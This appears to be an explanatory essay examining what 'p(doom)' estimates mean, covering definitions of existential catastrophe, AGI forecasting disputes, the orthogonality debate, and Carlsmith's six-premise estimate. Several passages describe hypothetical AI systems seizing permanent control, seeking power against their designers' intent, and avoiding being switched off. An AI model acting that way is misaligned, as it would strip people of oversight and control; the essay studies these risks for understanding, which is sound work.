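The forecaster's unconditional estimate is 10% in both cases. The question "Will AI kill everyone by 2036?" doesn't mention superintelligence, and it would have an answer even if superintelligence turned out to be a confused idea (some critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity). The lack of a definition is therefore a strong objection to conditional estimates but a weaker one to unconditional estimates. If the forecaster based her 10% only on an argument about superintelligence, a confusion in the concept would leave the estimate unsupported, but people would still know what she had predicted.

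### What counts as an existential catastrophe?

Definitions of "doom" usually go back to Bostrom and to Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) has a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves considers the two essentially equivalent. Extinction destroys potential anyway, and Ord explains, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, that he doesn't mean "humanity" to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*.

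Ord's and Bostrom's lists of examples differ more than their definitions. Ord lists three kinds of catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia that nobody can escape. Bostrom lists four: extinction and three defined by "technological maturity", which means close to the highest feasible levels of productivity and control over nature. In those three, humanity never reaches maturity, reaches it in a form that is bad and can't be fixed, or reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them.

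Under Bostrom's scheme, ten billion people living in comfort for a million years with technology slightly better than today's would count as permanent stagnation, and so as an existential catastrophe. This would not be a dystopia in Ord's sense, which is a world "with little or no value", but it might still fit his general definition of existential catastrophe.

*Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of a book of humanities criticism called *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's definition makes a glorious posthuman future obligatory, so that anything less is a failure. It also objects that he classes genocide as a merely local risk. A technical term can leave out genocide without implying that genocide matters less, although Bostrom invited the complaint by calling history's worst disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The objection about the posthuman future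 matters more for p(doom), because someone who sees nothing catastrophic in humanity living comfortably without ever becoming posthuman should report a lower figure than Bostrom would, even if they both think that outcome equally likely.

### The value judgment inside the number

Bostrom accepts that what counts as a risk depends on an evaluation. The 2013 paper uses an ethical standard, whereas his earlier paper *Existential Risks* described people as irreversibly crippled if they lost most of their potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* mentions worlds in which people deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable than they realise, such as machines that can't feel. Those people would have got what they wanted, but by the ethical standard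 they would have lost nearly everything of value.

It is harder to judge whether replacement by machines that can feel counts as doom. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life originating on Earth, so by his definition humanity could outlive every human being. Greaves agrees that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe, as long as the replacements are intelligent and sentient. Most people who read a p(doom) in a newspaper would be surprised to learn that it might not count the death of every human as doom.

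Two forecasters might both see a 10% chance that AI kills all humans and then builds a large, happy civilisation of its own, and agree on every other fact, including whether the machines would be conscious. One thinks a machine's happiness is worth as much as a person's, so she leaves this 10% out of her p(doom). The other thinks it is worth nothing and includes the 10%. Their p(doom)s differ by ten percentage points, and no observation could show that either had predicted better.

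The same thing happens in less exotic cases, because someone has to decide how much loss is enough. The definition Greaves favours is based on expected value. In simplified form, let V be the value of humanity's future, with immediate extinction scored as zero. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

(E[V] − E[V given C]) ÷ E[V] > α,

where α is some large fraction. (Her full version uses a causal form of "given C", so that merely discovering a hidden dictatorship doesn't count as a catastrophe.) Greaves suggests 90% for α, but says that 50% would also be reasonable. If the future has an expected value of 100 now and would have 30 after a certain event, the loss is 70%, and the event is an existential catastrophe on one threshold and not on the other. She regards this looseness as appropriate, because the concept is itself loose. That is a fair position for a philosopher defining a concept,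 but it is awkward for anyone who wants to attach a percentage to it.

The formula also makes the classification depend on what a person already expects. Suppose an optimist puts the expected value of the future at 90 and a pessimist puts it at 10, and both agree that an event would reduce it to 5. That is a loss of 94% by the optimist's estimate and 50% by the pessimist's. If α is 90%, the event counts as an existential catastrophe only by the optimist's estimate.

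"Permanent" causes a similar difficulty. Greaves describes a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. This regime has destroyed none of humanity's potential if potential means the best future that remains possible, but it may have destroyed about 99% if potential means expected value. Greaves prefers the expected-value reading, arguing that a tiny chance of escape shouldn't stop something so terrible from counting as an existential catastrophe.

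Talking only about extinction is a simple way to remove most of the value judgments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recommends this after finding that people on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Greaves doubts that purely descriptive definitions help, since people who agree on which events count will then disagree about how bad those events are. For a forecast, though, that is an improvement, because the disagreement about values no longer affects the probability and is visible in the estimate of what is at stake. But the narrower term leaves out permanent dictatorship and permanent rule by AI over living humans, which many people fear as much as extinction.

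### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Ord uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, and calls an existential catastrophe "the point where we failed". Kasirzadeh argues that writers on AI risk have usually had this kind of event in mind, and contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions from AI weaken economies, governments and public trust, until a shock that a stronger society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

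Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a story set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence and no AI system trying to take over. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators to break into homes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

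A forecaster who understands p(doom) as the chance of an AI takeover would give this story no weight. One who understands it as the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI should include it if the collapse would be permanent, but that is doubtful. To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without finishing off humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread and economic damage of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Bostrom expected that civilisation would eventually recover even from a complete collapse, and wrote that a plausible story of permanent collapse has to include a reason why recovery would not happen.

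Someone could think a gradual collapse is fairly likely but a permanent one is very unlikely. A single p(doom) would hide these two beliefs, even though together they might justify spending a lot on power grids and food stores.

### One set of beliefs, three answers

The following numbers are invented. Each is the probability that one person, Ruth, assigns to one of five mutually exclusive outcomes beginning in the period shown.

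| Outcome | By 2050 | 2051–2100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| AI takes permanent control and humans survive | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| People use AI to set up a permanent dictatorship | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Disruptions from AI add up to a permanent collapse | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| People leave everything to AI and settle into a comfortable, permanent plateau | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| **All five** | **7%** | **13%** | **20%** |

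A journalist asks Ruth for the chance that AI kills everyone by 2050, and she says 1%. A colleague who works on controlling AI systems asks for the chance that AI takes over this century, whether or not it kills people. She adds the first two rows and says 5%. A philosopher who has read Bostrom asks for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century, and she says 20%. All three could report her answer as "Ruth's p(doom)". A reader who saw the three reports in order might conclude she was becoming more frightened, although she hadn't changed her mind.

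Suppose Ruth reads *Endgame Philosophy* and decides that a comfortable plateau is not a catastrophe. Her estimate falls from 20% to 13%, even though she hasn't learned anything about AI and none of the figures in the table have changed.

Ambiguity of this size could account for many of the differences between published estimates. Hinton and Amodei might have nearly the same expectations, even though Hinton gives 10–20% for extinction and Amodei gives 25% for things going "really, really badly." But ambiguity can't account for all the differences. Ruth's lowest and highest answers differ by a factor of about 25 in odds, while LeCun's and Yampolskiy's differ by a factor of about a hundred million, so the two men must also disagree about what is likely to happen.

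A rough number can also be clearer than the words it replaces. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, and they use the episode to argue against such estimates. It can equally be used to defend them, because if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, her listeners would not have known that she put the chance of doom at roughly one in seven.

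### Does a precise question solve the problem?

One reply is that anyone asking for a p(doom) can easily remove the ambiguity by stating the outcome, the date and the conditions, as Ruth's journalist did. Forecasting sites do this with resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether an event has happened. Caplan and Yudkowsky did the same for their bet.

The reply is correct about extinction. It shows that p(doom) can have a clear meaning, but not that most published figures do. For AGI and superintelligence, however, precise criteria often define something other than what people usually mean by those terms. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, "Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?" When they wrote in 2024, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 forecasters was 96%. Taken at face value, that figure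 would have persuaded the two sceptics that managing the arrival of AGI should be a global priority.

But the criteria defined "parity" by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% forecast under that definition, but considered the definition so watered down that the forecast meant little for policy. They argue that good exam results don't even show whether an AI can replace workers. A law student with top marks may still be unable to calm a furious client or notice that a witness is lying, and the gap between exam results and useful work can be much larger for AI systems.

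Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary for the same reason. In late July 2026, the Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The earlier date is for a system that can pass a handful of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The later date is for one that can pass harder tests, such as assembling a complicated model car with robotic equipment. About 1,800 people had answered one question and about 1,900 the other. The two groups may have differed, but both came from the same website, so the four-year gap is probably due mostly to the definitions.

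The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a much later median year for AGI, 2050, from a panel of experts surveyed in April and May 2026. The institute's definition was far more demanding, requiring the AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date was also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. Combining the two medians gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so an unconditional median would be later still.

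Definitions may not explain the whole gap between 2028 and 2050. Metaculus forecasters are volunteers who choose their own questions, while the institute recruited its panel, and the two groups may well disagree about how fast AI is improving. Separating the two causes would require asking both groups the same question.

### When AGI may already be here

The definition of AGI became a practical question in September 2026, because people disagreed about whether OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, already qualified. An article in Expansión was headlined "AGI has arrived", and Gary Marcus disputed the claim.

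Some of the evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a different harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The foundation treated the lower score as the one for comparing models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

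Suppose a forecasting site had asked whether any AI would score at least 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. Even with that exact threshold and deadline, the answer would have depended on a choice of software that the question's writer might not have thought to specify. An agreed score would still not have settled whether Astra was AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, because solving puzzles is weak evidence about whether a system is better than most good accountants, editors and tax lawyers.

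The institute handles the remaining vagueness by asking whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This keeps the forecast close to what people care about, because a panel can ignore technicalities that would decide the outcome under a written rule. But forecasters then have to predict expert opinion as well as AI progress, and experts may raise their standards as machines improve.

### What precision can lose

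A useful question about catastrophe should have an answer that people can determine and that bears on what they fear. Human extinction by a given date meets both criteria, except that nobody would be left to confirm it. An AI's exam scores can be checked, but they do not bear on what people fear. "The permanent loss of humanity's potential" does, but people could not confirm it, because even someone living under a world dictatorship could not know it would last forever.

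Loss of control is the hardest outcome to define and may be the most important, since many people who fear AI expect it to come before any deaths. Suppose a forecaster replaces "AI takes control" with "AI systems hold more than a trillion dollars that no human can legally direct". An accountant could check this, but an AI could control a government by persuading its ministers, without holding any money. An automated pension fund might also meet the criterion while only paying pensions. A low probability for this event would then falsely reassure people who had asked about loss of control.

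Narayanan and Kapoor face the same trade-off in their own recommendations. They want forecasters to predict effects on jobs or military spending on AI, and researchers to measure how people's work changes when they use AI. They concede that such outcomes are harder to define and measure unambiguously than a benchmark score.

Asking several questions reduces the problem. If Ruth published her whole table, readers could add up the rows they regard as doom. A reader who cares only about extinction would get 2% by 2100, and a follower of Bostrom would get 20%. But the table would not make "permanent control" easier to recognise, and two readers who both accepted her 3% for that row might be imagining quite different worlds.

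## Do the numbers push aside the conceptual questions?

Ruth could publish her whole table without explaining why she thinks an AI would try to take control at all. Critics who say the numbers push aside the conceptual questions think the real disagreement is about that missing reasoning.

1. Whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe depends on what intelligence, goals, control and value are, and informed people hold rival views about them.
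2. Records of how often things happened in the past can't settle which view is right.
3. A single credence averages over the rival views without examining any of them.
4. A p(doom) therefore hides what is in dispute, and people who trade p(doom)s neglect the questions that matter most.

The third premise follows from the arithmetic of probability. Suppose there are two views about the goals of machines. On the open view, a highly intelligent machine could want anything. On the moral view, it would work out what is right and do it, and (to keep things simple) nobody would come to harm. Then

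P(doom) = P(open view) × P(doom given open view).

One forecaster thinks the open view is 20% likely to be true, and that doom is 50% likely if it is. Another is certain of the open view but expects engineers to cope, and thinks doom is only 10% likely. Both report a p(doom) of 10%, so someone who sees only those figures can't tell that the two disagree about the open view. A good argument for that view could raise the first forecaster's estimate to 50% but would not change the second's.

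A bare number does hide the reasoning behind it, as the example suggests, but the example doesn't show whether people who exchange numbers also neglect that reasoning. That depends on how they spend their time. Some critics are sure they do neglect it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the right reply to Coxon and Hubinger is to address how they frame the subject rather than their probabilities. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, complaining that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and then keep adding dubious ones.

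### One word, two meanings

A paper by two philosophers shows how a conceptual dispute can hide inside an argument that looks ready for numbers. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual case for AI catastrophe to two premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: people could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
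- Premise 2: an AI with any level of intelligence could have any goal.
- Conclusion: superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The name comes from geometry. If intelligence runs along one axis of a graph and goals along another at right angles to it, an agent could be at any point, so a superintelligence could care about nothing except paperclips.

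Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, as long as "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have. A machine with enough of it to outdo people at virtually every mental task would be hard for them to control. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. A chess program with more of this plays better chess but still doesn't evaluate whether chess is worth playing.

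If a word changes its meaning between an argument's premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, rivers have banks and banks lend money, but it doesn't follow that part of a river lends money, because "banks" means something different in each premise.

The obvious fix is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and Müller and Cannon try both. The first is general intelligence. People sometimes reconsider their goals, and a man raised to count grains of sand might decide that he was wasting his life. A machine that outdoes people in every domain should be able to do the same, so it is no longer obvious that it could keep just any goal.

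Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. Writers on AI risk imagine such a program becoming dangerous when it realizes that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon object that a machine able to think about its situation outside the game has more than instrumental intelligence. They list thoughts that an imaginary "AlphaGo+++" is supposed to have, such as robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and thoughts it is supposed never to have, such as that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find no good reason why it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

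They don't conclude that AI is safe. A powerful instrumental system could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly. They also accept that they may be the ones who are mistaken.

### Why multiplying the premises doesn't help

A forecaster might hope to deal with Müller and Cannon's objection by giving each premise a probability. Suppose she gives the first 80% and the second 90%, and treats them as independent. Then

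P(both premises) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

If the argument is valid, the conclusion must be at least 72% likely, because it is true whenever both premises are. But if "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, 72% is only the probability that both premises are true, and the conclusion could have any probability. In the argument about rivers, both premises have a probability of 1, so their product is 1, yet the conclusion is false.

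To make her argument valid, she must restate the second premise so that it concerns general intelligence, and then give the new premise its own probability. The product is still 72% if she gives it 90%, but 4% if she gives it 5%. To choose between these, she must decide whether a machine that can think about anything would reconsider its goals, the question she hoped to avoid by multiplying. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne divide the case for catastrophe into steps, and for the same reason they must use each word in the same sense throughout.

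The premises also don't clearly distinguish what could happen from what would. One of the two philosophers posted the paper on LessWrong and asked for criticism. In the thread, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a reader objected that hardly anyone believes superintelligent AI would definitely escape human control, and that the common belief is only that it could. An author replied that this was an important point and that the argument might then have a different form.

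The same ambiguity affects the orthogonality thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal from the claim that it is about equally likely to come with any goal. The first claim is much easier to defend and is enough to show that there is some risk, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of that risk.

### Would an intelligent machine change its goals?

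The Swedish mathematician Häggström replied to the paper within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he contends that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which is considering whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, so it should nearly always keep its present one. It would switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy it for refusing and offered it a huge number of paperclips for agreeing, but only because switching would then lead to more paperclips.

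On this account, the machine could understand that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the world's happiness, but it wouldn't care. So Häggström denies that the machine is incapable of moral thoughts. A commenter in the LessWrong thread made a similar point, that an agent can consider any proposition without being moved by it.

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do revise their goals and act on the new ones. But people with high general intelligence end up wanting very different things. Another commenter gave the examples of the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who wanted to prove Fermat's last theorem, and a Buddhist who wants to enter nirvana. For reflection to protect humanity, it would have to lead most intelligent machines to goals that people could live with. One of the two replied that they assumed only that the results of reflection would not be random.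 That assumption is too weak, because machines might all reflect and conclude that humans had enslaved them.

Häggström admits that his reply would fail if there were an objectively correct morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and any agent who discovered it would act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a superintelligent machine could not go on caring only about paperclips. He also concedes that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable goals of this kind are possible.

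### Can a philosophical doubt have a probability?

Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but can't rule it out, so he proposes to give it a credence, as he would any other uncertain claim. Writing T for the Tall Order,

P(doom) = P(T) × P(doom given T) + P(not T) × P(doom given not T).

Suppose doom is 20% likely if T is false and impossible if T is true. A credence of 50% in T then reduces p(doom) from 20% to 10%. (Calling doom impossible if T is true is generous. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion that the correct morality might demand as much pleasure as possible, in which case an obedient machine would have reason to replace human brains with something that enjoys itself more efficiently.)

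Häggström argues that since P(T) is below 1, the risk remains above zero and the conclusion stands. But the same reasoning would support almost any argument for a risk. A person who gave the slightest credence to a pharaoh's curse could use it to show that the curse poses an existential risk. Häggström recognizes this problem and says that he doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. He puts the risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10%. His conclusion then depends on how large P(T) is, and he gives no method for estimating it.

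His proposal also conflicts with standard probability theory, which gives every necessary truth a probability of 1 and every necessary falsehood a probability of 0. The Tall Order is plausibly either necessarily true or necessarily false, like a claim of arithmetic. A credence of 50% would then be a mistake either way. A 50% credence that Müller and Cannon have found a logical gap would also be a mistake, because an argument with a fixed meaning is either valid or not.

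Betting shows why the theory is so strict. Someone whose credence in a theorem is 0.7 would accept 70 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the theorem is true. Since a theorem is always true, she is certain to lose 30 pence. To avoid every such loss, she would have to know all of mathematics. Savage worried that his theory required a person to calculate a remote digit of pi before betting on it, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

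Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) set out a less demanding theory, which replaced what is logically possible with what is possible as far as a person knows. Until she works out the digit, it could be any of the ten for all she knows, so she can sensibly give a 10% probability to its being a 7. She would still lose money on the bet if she was wrong, but neither she nor an equally ignorant bookmaker could tell in advance which side to take.

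*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that reasons in a similar way. It treats mathematical statements like shares that pay out if they turn out to be true, and sets their prices so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. The prices become more accurate as more statements are proved. If no quick method can predict the digits of pi, the algorithm learns to give each possible value of a digit a probability of about 10%, long before it can calculate that digit.

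It is therefore defensible to be 50% confident in a claim that is either necessarily true or necessarily false. But Garrabrant's algorithm learns from proofs, and moral philosophy has no steady supply of them. If one philosopher gives the Tall Order 5% and another gives it 60%, they may never find evidence that brings their estimates closer or shows which of them had better judgment. Häggström mentions the algorithm in a footnote and says it is unclear whether such claims need it.

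Assigning a probability makes even less sense when the doubt is about how to use a word. Whether a machine that never questions its goal counts as "generally intelligent" is partly a decision about what to call it. Being 40% confident that it does is much like being 40% confident that 4 is a fairly large number.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

In autumn 2026, a public quarrel broke out over whether it makes sense to call machines simply more intelligent than people. On 20 September, Scott Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport, and instead explained in writing why he doubts AI doom.

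One of those reasons, which Alexander quotes in his reply, is that people who fear AI treat intelligence as an amount of power, on a scale that runs from animals to dull humans to clever humans to a machine that knows everything. Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

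Alexander replies that he doesn't need anything so philosophical. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He adds that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI models, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores.

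He also mentions *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 spoof paper that pretends to prove that no machine could be larger than a human. Although "larger" has no single meaning (a snake is longer than a person but not taller), a cruise ship is still larger than a person.

Alexander's predictions have been more accurate than Pinker's. The two had already argued about this in 2022, when language models still failed at very simple sums. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson (2022) recalls that GPT-3's blunders impressed Pinker and his allies more than its abilities did, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by the abilities. Later models stopped making those blunders. Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese account of his letter.

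The evidence for a single factor is less decisive than it sounds. A child's shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, although neither affects the other. Similarly, AI companies train each new model with more computing power and data, which could raise many separate abilities at once. The factor also covers only what the benchmarks measure, which doesn't include whether a system could seize and keep power.

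Even a strong factor wouldn't show how far a trend will go. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* criticises the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner for comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a primary school pupil and GPT-4 to a clever teenager. The comparison makes progress look like a straight line, but nobody has shown that the steps are equal, or that school years measure one thing. This is a fair objection to anyone who extends the line to predict a date.

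But Alexander's cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, so it is larger however one combines the measurements. Similarly, if AI outdoes people at every mental task, it will be more intelligent than they are, whether or not intelligence is one quantity. Alexander expects AI to do so eventually, even though present systems are far better at some tasks than at others.

The harder question is what such a machine could do. Pinker's remark about experiments matters more here than his doubts about measurement, because a machine that reasons better than any biologist may still have to wait three weeks for cells to grow. How much that would slow it down depends on what it was trying to do, and can't be determined from correlations between benchmark scores.

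Little of this is visible in the odds. Pinker (2026), in his November rejoinder *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, puts Alexander's probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and points out that this is higher than the chance of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire of the quarrel, reports that Pinker called such estimates "moods with decimal points". Robbins's fictional Rand gives Pinker a point for this and Alexander one for defending calculation, then declares the maths nonsense because nobody has defined the machine. That goes too far, since a forecast of extinction by a certain date needs no such definition. Still, someone who knew only Alexander's odds and Pinker's scorn for them would not know that the speed of experiments was in dispute.

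### Treating a choice as fate

The physicist Michael Nielsen objects to treating p(doom) like a weather forecast, a mistake that even someone who had settled every question about intelligence could make. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he takes the danger seriously but refuses to give a p(doom), because what happens depends on what people choose. He became frustrated at repeatedly hearing employees of AI companies use the term fatalistically, as if their own decisions had no effect. He calls p(doom) a "conceptual hazard", a concept that can lead people into error merely because they use it.

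The obvious reply is that a p(doom) can take choices into account. Suppose the risk is 2% if AI companies slow down and 40% if they race, and that they are equally likely to do either. Then

P(doom) = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 21%.

Someone with no say in what the companies do can reasonably use the 21%. It is a strange figure for the head of one of those companies to quote, because half of it rests on a guess about decisions he will help to make. Isaac Levi and some other philosophers of decision go further and hold that a person can't coherently assign probabilities to the options he is still choosing between. Even on a less strict view, the executive should use the 2% and the 40% instead.

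Nielsen's objection therefore applies to an unconditional figure stated by someone with influence. It doesn't apply to the two conditional figures, which support slowing down much more clearly than the 21% does. But conditional estimates can also encourage fatalism if they cover too few options. A forecaster who considers only racing and slowing down leaves out options nobody has thought of yet. Nielsen remembers when many people thought a calamitous population explosion was unstoppable, and warns against confusing "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution".

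Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, worries about who makes the predictions and what they gain. Her book *Prophecy* is about prediction and power from ancient oracles to AI. In an interview with The Irish Times in September 2026, she said that predictions are guesses rather than facts, and that people's wishes influence them. In a post that the newspaper quotes, she wrote that prophets "impose their view of the future on you" and that the future "gets produced" rather than predicted. She thinks panic over AI forecasts adds to the danger, because frightened people hand power to anyone who promises safety, possibly including the executives whose products caused the fear.

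This is a good reason to ask who benefits from a forecast, but not to think the forecast is wrong. Low estimates can serve interests too, since a company that sells AI chips profits if governments think the danger is imaginary. Véliz also makes a probability judgment herself. She describes forecasters as clueless about AI catastrophe, yet considers the low figures from superforecasters probably more accurate than the high ones from other experts. If some guesses can be closer to the truth than others, predictions are more than exercises of power.

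### Does asking for a number bring the concepts out?

People who ask for p(doom) estimates can reply that sharing numbers starts the conceptual discussion. Two colleagues who both call the risk "serious" might work together for years before noticing that one means 1% and the other 60%. Once they share their numbers, each has a reason to ask what the other is assuming.

Forecasters may find that they disagree about something like the Tall Order. If doom is 40% likely when the Tall Order is false and impossible when it is true, raising one's credence in it from 10% to 90% lowers p(doom) from 36% to 4%. A forecaster who does this calculation learns that moral philosophy affects her estimate more than most facts about computer chips do, and could spend more of her time on it.

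This works only when the numbers differ and somebody asks why. The two forecasters at the start of this section both said 10%, so they would have thought they agreed. It is better to ask each forecaster for a number and for the one belief that would change it most, which would immediately show how those two differ.

Individual cases offer some evidence about which effect is more common. Specialists seem to both give numbers and analyse concepts. Müller worked with Bostrom on a survey, published in 2016, in which experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040–50. Five years later he and Cannon published their objection to the argument itself. Häggström gives a figure of about 10% in the same paper where he analyses what intelligence and goals are. Pinker mocks Alexander's odds near the beginning of a rejoinder that takes nearly an hour to read, but its subtitle lists intelligence,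 consciousness, altruism and rationality as its subjects.

Many of the AI experts in Severin Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. This shows a neglect of concepts, but it doesn't show that a focus on numbers caused the neglect.

The charge looks most plausible for news coverage. When Hinton defended Hubinger's estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight*, the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." *Prospect* treats this as typical of coverage that showed little interest in where the claims came from. But a presenter who heard "AI could kill everyone" without a percentage might have been just as stunned and asked no better questions. A researcher could test whether the number makes a difference by giving one group of journalists an expert's reasons and another group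 the same reasons plus a p(doom), then comparing their questions.

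## Does splitting the argument into steps give a better number?

Forecasters who find it hard to say how likely an AI catastrophe is may find it easier to judge the things that would have to happen first. They divide the path to catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

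Suppose a schoolgirl has a 20% chance of getting into medical school, a 90% chance of graduating if she gets in, and a 50% chance of becoming a surgeon if she graduates. Her chance of becoming a surgeon is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 9%. The 90% is conditional on getting in, so a forecaster who instead used the graduation rate among everyone who wanted to be a doctor would get far too low an answer.

### Carlsmith's six premises

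The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first made public in April 2021 while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans and understand what they could do with power over people. He calls such a system misaligned if it seeks power in ways its designers didn't intend. The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070.

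| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
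| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he might add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. He added the new total to the report but no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them he had changed his mind about.

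Carlsmith acknowledged that his original figure was unstable. When he put in low and high values for each premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The inputs are also dated, but someone who now considers the first premise certain and accepts his other five numbers would still get only about 8%.

Most of the inputs are judgments. Carlsmith could draw on Open Philanthropy's research into AI progress for the first premise. However, his 40% for the fifth is based on little more than a sense that the world would be in serious trouble after a trillion dollars of damage, but might still "get its act together". He wrote that he hadn't thought very much about the sixth.

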